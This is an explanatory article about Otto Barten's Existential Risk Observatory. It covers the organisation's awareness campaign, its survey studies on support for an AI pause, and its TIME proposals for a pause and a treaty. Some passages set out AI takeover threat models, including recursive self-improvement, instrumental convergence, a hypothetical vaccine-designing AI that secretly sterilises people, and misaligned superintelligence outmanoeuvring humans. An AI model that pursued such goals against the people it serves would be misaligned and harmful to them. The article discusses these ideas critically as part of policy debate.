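# Otto Barten, the Existential Risk Observatory and its proposals for an AI pause and treaty

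## How the Observatory began and what it set out to do

Otto Barten is a Dutch physicist, sustainable energy engineer and entrepreneur. In May 2021 he founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a small non-profit in Amsterdam that tries to lower the risk of human extinction by making the public aware of it. Its main concern is advanced AI. Its staff write newspaper articles, survey readers, organise debates and give policy advice. Readers outside the Netherlands mostly know Barten for two proposals in TIME magazine. In July 2023 he called for an immediate halt to training more powerful AI models, and in November 2024 he proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would halt training only once they judged the risk unacceptable. The original plan included neither proposal and was mostly about getting articles into Dutch newspapers.

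An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes the conventional picture, in which advanced AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions build up until society can no longer recover. The Observatory works mainly with the conventional picture and mostly uses "existential risk" to mean extinction. It worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The fear is that AGI could lead to extinction through loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Alignment researchers try to prevent this with technical methods for making AI systems act in line with human values or intentions.

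Barten came to use the term "AI pause" for a government-enforced halt to training models above a set level of capability or computation. If lawmakers base the limit on computation, they need a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which rules apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Limiting capability requires testing the models, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes to do this, some of which have since changed their names.

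The Observatory was almost two years old when the idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to step in if they did not. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. The letter also drew anger, which van Heezik (2023) describes in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, a critical article in the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer. Researchers at the DAIR institute objected that the letter ignored harm AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

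### From wind turbines to extinction

Barten has a bachelor's degree in theoretical physics from Groningen and a master's in sustainable energy technology from Delft, according to his speaker biography from London Futurists (2022), a British discussion group. He built wind turbines, then founded and later sold a start-up that charged electric cars when solar and wind power were most plentiful. He was also an activist with Extinction Rebellion. Van Heezik calls him a "student" who announced an x-risk club on an internet forum, which does not fit this career.

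In a podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), Barten traced his change of direction to a lecture by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One reason was the size of the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. Barten finds these figures realistic, though they are Ord's considered judgement and no data could confirm them. The other reason was timing. In 2020 Barten reckoned that his start-up needed about ten years to reach scale, and that AGI might arrive in that time. AGI would then either solve the car-charging problem trivially or, if it went badly, wipe out humanity.

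He seems to have thought about regulation from early on. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Barten apparently wrote before the Observatory existed, proposes that policymakers apply the precautionary principle and put off AGI until its risks fall below a certain level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had discussed the idea with the author, disagreed. One commenter asked whether such a policy would only create urgency, secrecy and distrust among nations. The author responded to the worry that a campaign might hurt AI safety research by saying that a separate group could run it, perhaps one that called for less existential risk in general, which is close to what Barten then set up.

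### The case for telling the public

Barten presented the new organisation to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do most good, in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*, a forum post signed with his first name, Otto (2021). He argued that most people have never heard of existential risk or its main sources. Researchers who know about it understandably put their research first, so communication to a general audience is neglected even within a neglected field, and Barten knew of no other organisation devoted to it. He expected wider awareness to reduce the risk by increasing five things: the talent available to work on it, the funding, the number of institutes, the priority given to the problem (also by people who in principle already knew of it), and the diversity of those working on it, which should make the response more robust.

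The early steps were plausible enough in 2021. The argument depends mostly on the step from awareness to the five benefits, and Barten offered no evidence for it. He gave no precedent from another cause and no estimate of how many informed readers it takes to produce one researcher. He also did not discuss how alarm about AI can send talent and money into building it. A newly worried graduate may well apply to Anthropic, for example. Van Heezik recalls that Musk and others founded OpenAI with the declared aim of making AI that benefits humanity, and that people who had left OpenAI then founded Anthropic, which competes on safety.

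Barten addressed the fear that publicity about existential risk could cause harm, including panic, depression, passivity, politicisation and the crowding out of other important topics. He replied that The Guardian, The Economist and The New Yorker had already covered existential risk, and that his team had looked at reactions on social media and had not seen these effects to any significant extent. He also discussed information hazards, which are true information whose spread could help someone do harm. He said the team had consulted leading existential risk organisations, would copy the content and style of what those organisations had already published, and would leave out technical details of any particular danger.

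The precautions on information hazards seem adequate for opinion pieces. The reply to concerns about panic and politicisation is weaker, because it infers the effects of a successful campaign from coverage the public had barely noticed. The Observatory later argued that earlier books and articles had changed so little that a first attempt was unlikely to do harm. That argument is reasonable for a new campaign but becomes weaker as the campaign succeeds.

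The issue did become politicised, at least among Dutch campaigners. In June 2023 Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the protest movement PauseAI, helped to launch a petition asking politicians to take control of AI. He told van Heezik that he had given existential risk less space than in his first draft so that more people would sign. The digital rights groups Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom still refused, which van Heezik attributes to an aversion to the subject. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft, told van Heezik that talk of superintelligence distracts from present risks and helps technology companies avoid regulation. The Observatory was not particularly responsible for this division, but the 2021 reply had treated such division as unlikely.

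Otto Barten and his team planned a modest programme: a literature study, a website, an online conference in October 2021, articles in the traditional press, more social media activity and approaches to at least five organisations outside the field. They preferred newspapers because an article leaves room for a careful message and lends it credibility, whereas social media might force them to be more sensational than they wanted. The founders paid for everything themselves. The programme included no demand for a pause, a treaty or any other law, although Barten had apparently already argued for postponing AGI. In its opinion pieces, the Observatory was still asking the Dutch government in 2022 for what it called low-hanging fruit, such as extra AI safety research.

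### Two articles added to seven

The Observatory aimed to increase the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. It then announced that it had succeeded. By its count, national print media had published seven articles on existential risk and AI in 2021 without its involvement, and it had added two, which it calculated as a 29% increase. One appeared in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and the other in Het Parool, an Amsterdam daily.

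The sum is correct, but the numbers are small. On a base of seven, one article instead of two would have meant 14% and a missed target, so the result depended on one editor's decision. The comparison is with an imagined 2021 without the Observatory, and it assumes that the other seven articles would have appeared anyway and that no editor dropped another piece on the subject to make room. The count does not show whether Dutch coverage grew from one year to the next. Most importantly, it measures output, not what readers thought afterwards. The two printed articles are still useful evidence that a new organisation with no famous names could persuade newspaper editors to publish its work.

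The Observatory used readership figures to bridge that gap. The two papers together claimed about 1.2 million readers, some 12% of Dutch people between 20 and 65. The staff wrote that, according to research, 15 to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed, and about half of those changes last. The Observatory did not multiply these figures, but the result would mean 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind from two articles.

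The research is probably Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, whose figures match closely. They recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs (the number comes from a later correction, *Errata*, which doesn't change the conclusions). Each participant read one of five real op-eds with a libertarian message, or none, and answered questions immediately, after ten days and after thirty days. A second experiment did much the same with 2,181 journalists, legislative staff, academics and other professionals. The op-eds changed opinions on their own subjects but hardly at all on others. About half of the effect was gone after ten days, and the rest lasted until day thirty.

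This result does not directly support the figure of "15 to 20% of readers", because Coppock and colleagues had no direct measure of changed minds. They combined several answers into a scale and cut it at the midpoint of the control group, so half of that group counted as agreeing with the author. About 70% of the online workers who had read the op-ed counted as agreeing, a net shift of 20 percentage points. The researchers disclose that they had not registered this measure in advance. With other cut-offs, the average shift ranged from 13 to 21 points among the workers and from 6 to 12 among the professionals. The shift also varied by subject, and was only 10 or 11 points for an op-ed that played down climate change.

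These participants had also been given the article to read. Newspaper readers skip what bores them, and Coppock and colleagues warn that their estimates may be an upper bound. When they estimated real audiences, they assumed that at most a quarter of opinion-page readers read a given op-ed, and that between half and nearly all of a paper's readers look at those pages. On the same assumptions, the two Dutch articles had perhaps 150,000 to 290,000 readers, and the estimate of lasting changes of mind falls to somewhere between 11,000 and 29,000. This also assumes that an unfamiliar claim about human extinction is as persuasive as an argument about railway funding. It might be more persuasive, since few readers have a settled view to defend, or much less, since it sounds like science fiction. The Observatory later ran its own surveys on this.

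### Money, targets and members of parliament

For 2022 the Observatory aimed to publish at least three articles in leading Dutch media and three in leading American media, and to find outside funding. Its staff had compared six countries on how much each needed more awareness and how well the Observatory could work there. The United States and China scored high on need, but the Observatory had little capacity to work in China. It chose the Netherlands, which scored relatively low on need, mainly because it already had a foothold there.

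The Existential Risk Observatory made good progress in the Netherlands. In a comment that year, it reported that leading newspapers had printed four of its six op-eds, that a prominent columnist at NRC Handelsblad had taken up the subject, and that the chairwoman of the parliamentary committee on digitisation had agreed to a meeting. Progress in the United States was slower. Otto Barten's 2023 tally listed about ten articles in Dutch newspapers and one in TIME, so the Observatory appears to have missed its American target for 2022.

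Outside money arrived in the first half of 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $44,000 in general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a round whose largest grant was $1,274,000. Van Heezik stresses that Tallinn also co-founded FLI and owns part of Anthropic, so he could profit from public concern about AI safety, but adds that this does not amount to a conspiracy. The suspicion is fair to raise, but it explains little here because the grant was small and came a year after the founding, and the pause Barten went on to demand would have stopped Anthropic's training too. The more practical problem was the Observatory's dependence on a few like-minded donors. In November 2024 Barten named two further funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), called all the sums relatively modest, and said he had about five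 months of money left.

By the spring of 2023 the Observatory had also held its first public debate, at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre in Amsterdam. Its staff described the event in *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk awareness*, for others who want to hold similar events. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke by video link, and two members of parliament joined the panel: Queeny Rajkowski of the governing VVD and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. All 320 free seats were taken. The debate cost less than €2,000 and took two people about four weeks of full-time work each.

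The organisers wanted the experts to influence the politicians, and they deliberately invited no sceptic, since one might have made that less likely. Several people in the audience said afterwards that they would have liked more debate. Both politicians asked for a follow-up meeting, a real result for what the event cost, although the organisers warned that this was one issue among fifty for an MP.

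Barten's 2023 tally also includes a parliamentary motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the liberal party D66, asking for more research into AI safety. Parliament passed it unanimously, according to *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement of a second evening, at which she spoke. This seems to be the motion that the Observatory says parliament passed before the first debate, so the debate cannot have caused it. The op-eds and earlier meetings may have helped, but nobody has shown that they did.

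From then on the Observatory held its events around the international AI summits. On 31 October 2023, the afternoon before the first summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, it hosted Russell next door, according to London Futurists' announcement, *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*. The panel included Tallinn, the chief executive of ICFG and a journalist from The Economist. Tallinn and ICFG were both funders of the Observatory. For the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 the Observatory held an online event, with the British cabinet minister Michelle Donelan to open it and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as keynote speaker. Bengio was also the main guest at a debate tied to the Paris summit of February 2025.

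In 2021, public awareness was supposed to bring in researchers, money and institutes. By November 2024, it had a different purpose. In his funding appeal that month, Barten asked why anyone would solve a problem they do not see, and presented low public awareness as a major reason why legislators did not pass laws such as SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor had vetoed two months earlier.

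## Survey experiments on awareness and support for a pause

The Observatory's plan depended on articles changing what readers believe, and in December 2022 it began to test whether they do. Alexia Georgiadis ran the first study, which Otto (2023) described in *Paper Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She recruited 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands through the survey recruitment website Prolific. Each of the ten surveys had 50 participants and used one article or video about the dangers of AI. The English items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word explainer from Vox. The Dutch ones came from the newspapers AD and Trouw.

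Georgiadis used a pre-post survey, asking participants the same questions before and after they saw an item. For the indicator "Human Extinction Events", participants ranked the events they believed could cause human extinction in the next century. She counted their awareness as raised if they named AI only after seeing the item or ranked it higher than before. For the second indicator, "Human Extinction Percentage", participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. She counted any increase as an effect, and an unchanged or lower estimate as no effect.

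Awareness, as measured by the ranking question, rose in an average of 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' mean estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles, and women's answers changed more than men's. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, which is mildly reassuring to those who fear that alarm about AI would feed an arms race.

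### Two questions about a pause

The Observatory ran a second round in April 2023, a few weeks after the FLI open letter, with seven items and only American participants. This time it also asked whether AI laboratories should pause as the letter demanded, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if they did not pause quickly.

The Existential Risk Observatory reported that 24% of participants answered "yes" to a pause by laboratories before seeing an item, and 39% did afterwards. For a government moratorium, "yes" answers rose from 22% to 35%. The Observatory concluded that most participants thought development should stop or that a pause was worth considering, but this is a majority only if "maybe" answers are counted. After exposure, "yes" and "maybe" answers together made up 73% for the laboratory pause and 69% for the government moratorium. Participants also rated how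 likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. The average rose by up to 1.5 points, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 for two items from Fox News.

Support for a pause was highest among participants who saw the CNN or CNBC item. After seeing either one, 54% wanted the laboratories to pause. In the CNN item, Stuart Russell argued that AI experiments must stop, and in the CNBC item, Gary Marcus of New York University argued for a six-month pause. These participants had therefore heard an expert argue for the policy they were then asked about. The result is useful to campaigners, but it is weak evidence that learning about extinction risk is enough to make people want a pause. Barten's later argument that laws fail because the public does not see the problem depends on something closer to that claim.

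The Observatory gives the sample as 300 people in its post on the pause and as 350 in its post on awareness, although both cover the same round of surveys. Seven surveys of 50 people make 350, so the lower number is probably a mistake, unless the Observatory left one survey out.

### Seven items compared

One of the seven items was an article that Barten had written for TIME with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Another, also from TIME, was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk who wanted to shut AI development down. The Existential Risk Observatory reported these average changes:

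| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction by AI (percentage points) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Barten's article tied for last on the first measure and tied with Yudkowsky's on the second. The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55 to 62% for Fox News. But trust in the outlet cannot explain why one article moved estimates by 4 points and another in the same magazine moved them by 11, or why a Fox News video did as well as The Economist.

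The groups are also too small to rank the items reliably. If 40% of a group of 50 show raised awareness, the sampling margin is about 14 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. On the ranking question, The Economist scored 52% and three other items 48%, a difference well within that margin. Single answers can also shift the averages, since one participant who goes from 0 to 100% raises the mean of a group of 50 by two points. The Observatory suspected that a few very high answers had pushed up some of the averages. Yudkowsky's article may have had more effect than Barten's, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with many more readers to know.

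Commenting on the first study, Geoffrey Miller thought that the CNN report had done so well because of Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus pointed out that most of the report was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. Because the study used only one item per outlet and showed each item to only one group, it cannot separate the effect of the speaker from the effects of the outlet, format or length.

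### The missing control group

The most serious weakness of these surveys is that none had a control group that answered the same questions twice without seeing anything about AI in between. Participants who had just read that AI might kill everyone, and were then asked again to list causes of human extinction, could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Even those who didn't care about pleasing the researchers would have had AI on their minds, so the ranking question partly measures whether people remember what they read a few minutes earlier.

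Vasco Grilo objected on the forum to the scoring of the percentage question, because it counts a lower second estimate as "no effect" and ignores the size of a change. Suppose that 100 people read an article that has no influence on them. By chance, 30 give a higher estimate the second time, 30 give an estimate lower by the same amount, and 40 repeat their first answer. The mean is unchanged, but the Observatory's scoring would count awareness as having risen in 30% of readers.

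Otto replied that the paper also compared the mean estimates, and that the methodology section should have made this clear. This is a good answer for the rise from 13.5% to 20.3%, because any estimates that fell would lower the mean. Chance also explains little of the result on the ranking question. Only about 7% of participants named AI at the start. If a random 7% named it each time, 6 or 7% would name it for the first time on the second occasion, far below 40%. So the items changed people's answers, but it is unclear how much of that change reflected a change in belief.

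Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that the Observatory had not weighted its answers to correct for this. He also asked whether 300 people were enough. The Existential Risk Observatory replied only to the question about sample size, saying that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is true, but a larger sample from Prolific would be skewed in the same way. Weighting was feasible, since Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about a pause in the same month and adjusted the results to match the population.

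Because the responses were not weighted, the starting figure of 24% is a poor estimate of what Americans thought in April 2023. The lack of weighting matters less for the size of the change, unless Prolific users are easier to persuade than other Americans. They may be, because in the first study people with a bachelor's degree changed their estimates more than others did.

Participants also answered within minutes, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged this in 2023 and called for studies that follow people over time. In his November 2024 funding appeal, Barten nevertheless gave a "conversion rate" for the Observatory's articles. He wrote that 34 to 50% of readers newly connect AI to human extinction, and that about half of this effect remains over time. The first figure comes from groups of 50 survey participants, and the second apparently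 comes from the op-ed study by Coppock and colleagues, which did not test these articles or this subject.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Two political scientists in Zurich later ran much larger experiments with a control group. They tested a complaint that critics had also made about the open letter, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, mostly American and some British. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They too used Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology and gender.

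Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. On a scale from 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a second version of the question in the third experiment, with a scale from 1 to 10, the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Compared with reading no headlines, reading a few about extinction therefore had a small effect.

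The results on immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were mixed. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm went up slightly. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference was just short of significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

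This is good evidence against the idea that a person's worry about extinction crowds out their worry about bias or jobs. But critics of the open letter were often concerned about what governments and funders pay attention to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. For example, a survey of newspaper readers cannot show how a minister will assign a limited number of civil servants.

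### From 7% to 34%

The Observatory also uses its surveys to track awareness over time. It asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware, but not someone who answers only "technology". People answer before they have seen any material, so the lack of a control group does not affect this measure.

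The share of Americans aware of existential risk from AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory called this growth of 178%, but it was 78%, since 12.3 is 178% of 6.9. The organization suggested that news coverage after the release of ChatGPT caused the rise. The share was 15% in April 2024, the figure Barten cited to funders that November. It reached 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The 2026 survey had 300 participants, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. Chance would not normally produce the rise from 24% to 34%, but it could explain the rise from 12.3% to 15%.

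In comments on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, readers objected to how it measured awareness. One wrote that people may know the claims about AI but think three other dangers are more likely. The author agreed, but doubted that this made much difference, since few people have three other serious worries about extinction. The author also preferred the open question to asking for probabilities, because many participants would give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any existential risk from AI. This criticism also applies to the "Human Extinction Percentage" used in the earlier studies.

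The Observatory calls its method rough and says that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself. The upward trend is more believable than any single figure, provided that Prolific's user base has not changed much, but it is weak evidence of the Observatory's own influence. The author attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and a summer of heavily reported incidents with rogue AI systems.

### Agreement and action

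Many more people express concern when a pollster raises the subject. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival in September 2026. The best recent figure on the speed of development comes from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults drawn at random from the population. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought development was too slow. The margin of error is 2.9 points.

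Polls also show support for a pause. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16% opposed it. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. Perhaps many people see a temporary pause as a way to slow down.

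These figures are far above the 24% who said "yes" in April 2023, partly because more than a third of the Observatory's participants had chosen "maybe". They are also about twice the share of people who name AI as an extinction risk unprompted. Most supporters of a pause apparently back it without readily thinking of AI as an extinction risk, so low awareness does not explain well why there is no law. A better explanation may be that people agree with a pause but don't care enough to act.

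Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems.

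In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, by picking the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 vote and other characteristics. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

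This does not contradict the Observatory's surveys, because an article can convince someone that AI is dangerous without making them write to their representative. The method also only ranks themes, so the one in last place may still persuade some people. Three messages are few for such a broad theme, and participants did not have to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

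Trippenbach and colleagues' claim about mobilisation has held up less well than the message test. By September 2026 two members of Congress had proposed a pause, and Sanders was citing AI researchers' warnings about humanity's future in support of it. But according to Common Dreams, the AI issue that dominated the election season was the building of data centres near people's homes, a concrete concern that fits the claim.

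## What the TIME articles asked for, from February 2023 to May 2024

TIME published three opinion articles by Barten between February 2023 and May 2024, and in each he asked for something different. In the first, he and Roman Yampolskiy called for more AI safety research. In the second, he and PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, asked governments to forbid training any model likely to exceed GPT-4. In the third, which he wrote alone, he asked them to halt development once AI came close to being able to take over.

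Barten's own opinion probably changed less than the articles' proposals did. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, which he posted in November 2020, had already suggested a global treaty to postpone AGI. The FLI open letter came out a month after the first TIME article, and from then on he could ask for a pause without introducing the idea.

### The argument behind the articles

*Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023) argued that an AGI could do AI research itself and so improve AI, that the improved AI could do so again, and that this loop has no known theoretical limits. The result might be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, which would pursue whatever goal it had, even one that conflicted with human interests. *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction* (Barten and Meindertsma, 2023) gave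 three ways it might get such a goal: a malicious person sets it, well-meaning people fail to think it through, or training corrupts it. Humanity could then die out as a side effect, much as people have wiped out animal species while growing food.

The articles drew few published responses, nearly all of them forum comments. Barten posted the February 2023 and July 2023 articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they have six and three comments respectively, and on LessWrong, under the username otto.barten, where they have none. He does not seem to have posted the May 2024 article on either forum. Politicians and AI companies do not seem to have published any replies to the articles.

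One forum reader doubted that an AGI could improve itself, because humans are generally intelligent but cannot rewire their own neurons, and an AGI might not even know that it consists of code. Others replied that people have greatly extended their own thinking with writing and schools, and that language models could already write programs. Later developments have weakened the objection. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that AI development was heading towards systems that build and train their own successors without people driving each step. Development had not reached that point, but Anthropic warned that it could do so sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

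This still does not show that the loop would run out of control. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some capability scale, and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20 points. If every round instead adds at least as much as the one before, the gain grows without limit. Barten and his co-authors offered no evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and the phrase "no known theoretical limits" is consistent with both.

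Barten and Yampolskiy also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself and acquire resources. They imagined an AI asked to design a universal vaccine for a virus like COVID-19. It notices that the virus mutates inside people, concludes that fewer people would mean fewer mutations, and designs a vaccine that also makes people infertile. The example requires an AI that pursues only one goal and a drug regulator that misses the side effect. It illustrates how a harmless request could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

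Barten and Meindertsma were more certain of the outcome. They compared resisting a superintelligence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can predict that you will lose even though you cannot predict his moves. A forum reader called this a bad analogy because the smarter side does not always win from a worse position. The reader wrote that they could easily beat Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, if it played without its queen, and that they would lose a cage match to an angry bear despite having a PhD. Carlsen's past games also show how good he is, whereas there is no record of wars between humans and AI.

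The reply was that real conflicts, unlike chess, involve secrets, betrayal and new technology, all of which favour the more intelligent side, and that an AI would also know more and think much faster. Someone remarked that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its server farm, and the reply was that the AI might be launching the missile itself.

The critic is right that the analogy proves nothing, since humans would start out in control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. But the case for a pause does not depend on humans being certain to lose. In February, Barten and Yampolskiy had cited a survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely negative outcome. Many people would consider a risk of that size reason enough to stop, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that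 "we lose".

### Why Barten would not rely on alignment

AI companies hope to avoid this outcome through alignment. Barten and Meindertsma called this a gamble, because the companies do not expect to be able to control a superintelligence if alignment fails. This account of the field is narrower than the one Barten and Yampolskiy gave five months earlier, when they described safety researchers as working on both controlling and aligning future AI.

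The technical objection is that nobody can reliably make large neural networks do what people want. After training on limited data, a model may pursue the wrong goal in the outside world, which Barten and Meindertsma call inner misalignment. People usually solve such problems by trial and error, but a single failure with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. OpenAI itself called the problem an open research question. In May 2024 Barten added that some of the best researchers on aligning superhuman AI were dissatisfied and had left OpenAI.

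His other objection is that people do not agree on which values an AI should have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may want something very different from a textile worker in Bangladesh. Barten made this case most fully in late 2024, when he told Fleming (2024), in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?*, that "human values" is too vague to guide an all-powerful AI. If such an AI carried out a philosopher's written version of them across the world, he expected a dystopia worse than anything seen so far. He was somewhat less pessimistic about adding up individual preferences, as democracies do, but someone would still have to decide whether children and animals count. People might also want things that turn out badly for them, just as the people who built steam engines did not intend to change the climate.

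This argument for a pause is weaker than the technical one. People disagree about many things, but hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so disagreement about values is mainly a reason to fear tyranny, not extinction. The disagreement also matters most if nobody can correct the AI. If people could still change its instructions, they would have to settle who gives them, but not humanity's values in advance. Barten warned in May 2024 that a few politicians or chief executives could end up with absolute power.

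Barten gave a better reason in August 2023, in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. He argued that even if one company aligns its AI, another company or state could later build an unaligned one, so humanity is safe only if nobody can ever do that. Yudkowsky's answer had been a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned AI stops all others, for example by melting the specialised chips they need. Barten saw no sign that the companies planned such an act, and concluded that governments would have to regulate hardware and data worldwide. His argument holds unless aligned systems could defend people against unaligned ones. The post also drew more debate, with 39 comments on LessWrong.

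### A ban on anything beyond GPT-4

Barten and Yampolskiy's proposals in February 2023 were modest. They wanted companies to employ more than the roughly 100 people then working on the problem, and experts to look urgently into ways to make AI safe or regulate it internationally. They also recommended two books.

By July, Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to prohibit training any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, regulators would use a compute threshold. They would adjust it over time, since better algorithms get the same capability from less computation.

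Correcting the limit for better algorithms can lower it quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP and that algorithms become twice as efficient every year. A company then needs half as much computation each year to train an equally capable model, so the limit must also halve each year, reaching 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. If the computation that a dollar buys also doubles every two years, the cheapest forbidden training run will by then cost an eighth of what it did at the start. More organisations can afford to break the law each year, and the regulator has to keep estimating the efficiency of algorithms that companies prefer to keep secret.

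A limit on training also does not stop existing models from becoming more capable. In the 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Should we pause AI development*, Meindertsma himself pointed out that GPT-4 had become much more powerful once people connected it to other software and gave it long-term memory.

Barten and Meindertsma wanted the ban to start in the United States and Britain, where the leading laboratories were and where governments could act at very short notice. Competition between countries would then make a treaty necessary, and they proposed signing one at the AI safety summit Britain was planning for the autumn, preferably with China present. They also thought an international AI agency would help. In the longer term, governments would make sure new consumer hardware could not be used for large-scale training, and would closely monitor all hardware that could.

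They considered this realistic because only large companies and data centres could train such models. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, training GPT-4 took 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all such chips with equipment from one Dutch company, ASML, which makes it easier for governments to intervene. Anthropic was less confident in June 2026, admitting that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile siloes", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*. Both may be right, since inspectors can find a large stock of chips if someone has tracked it from the factory but may struggle otherwise.

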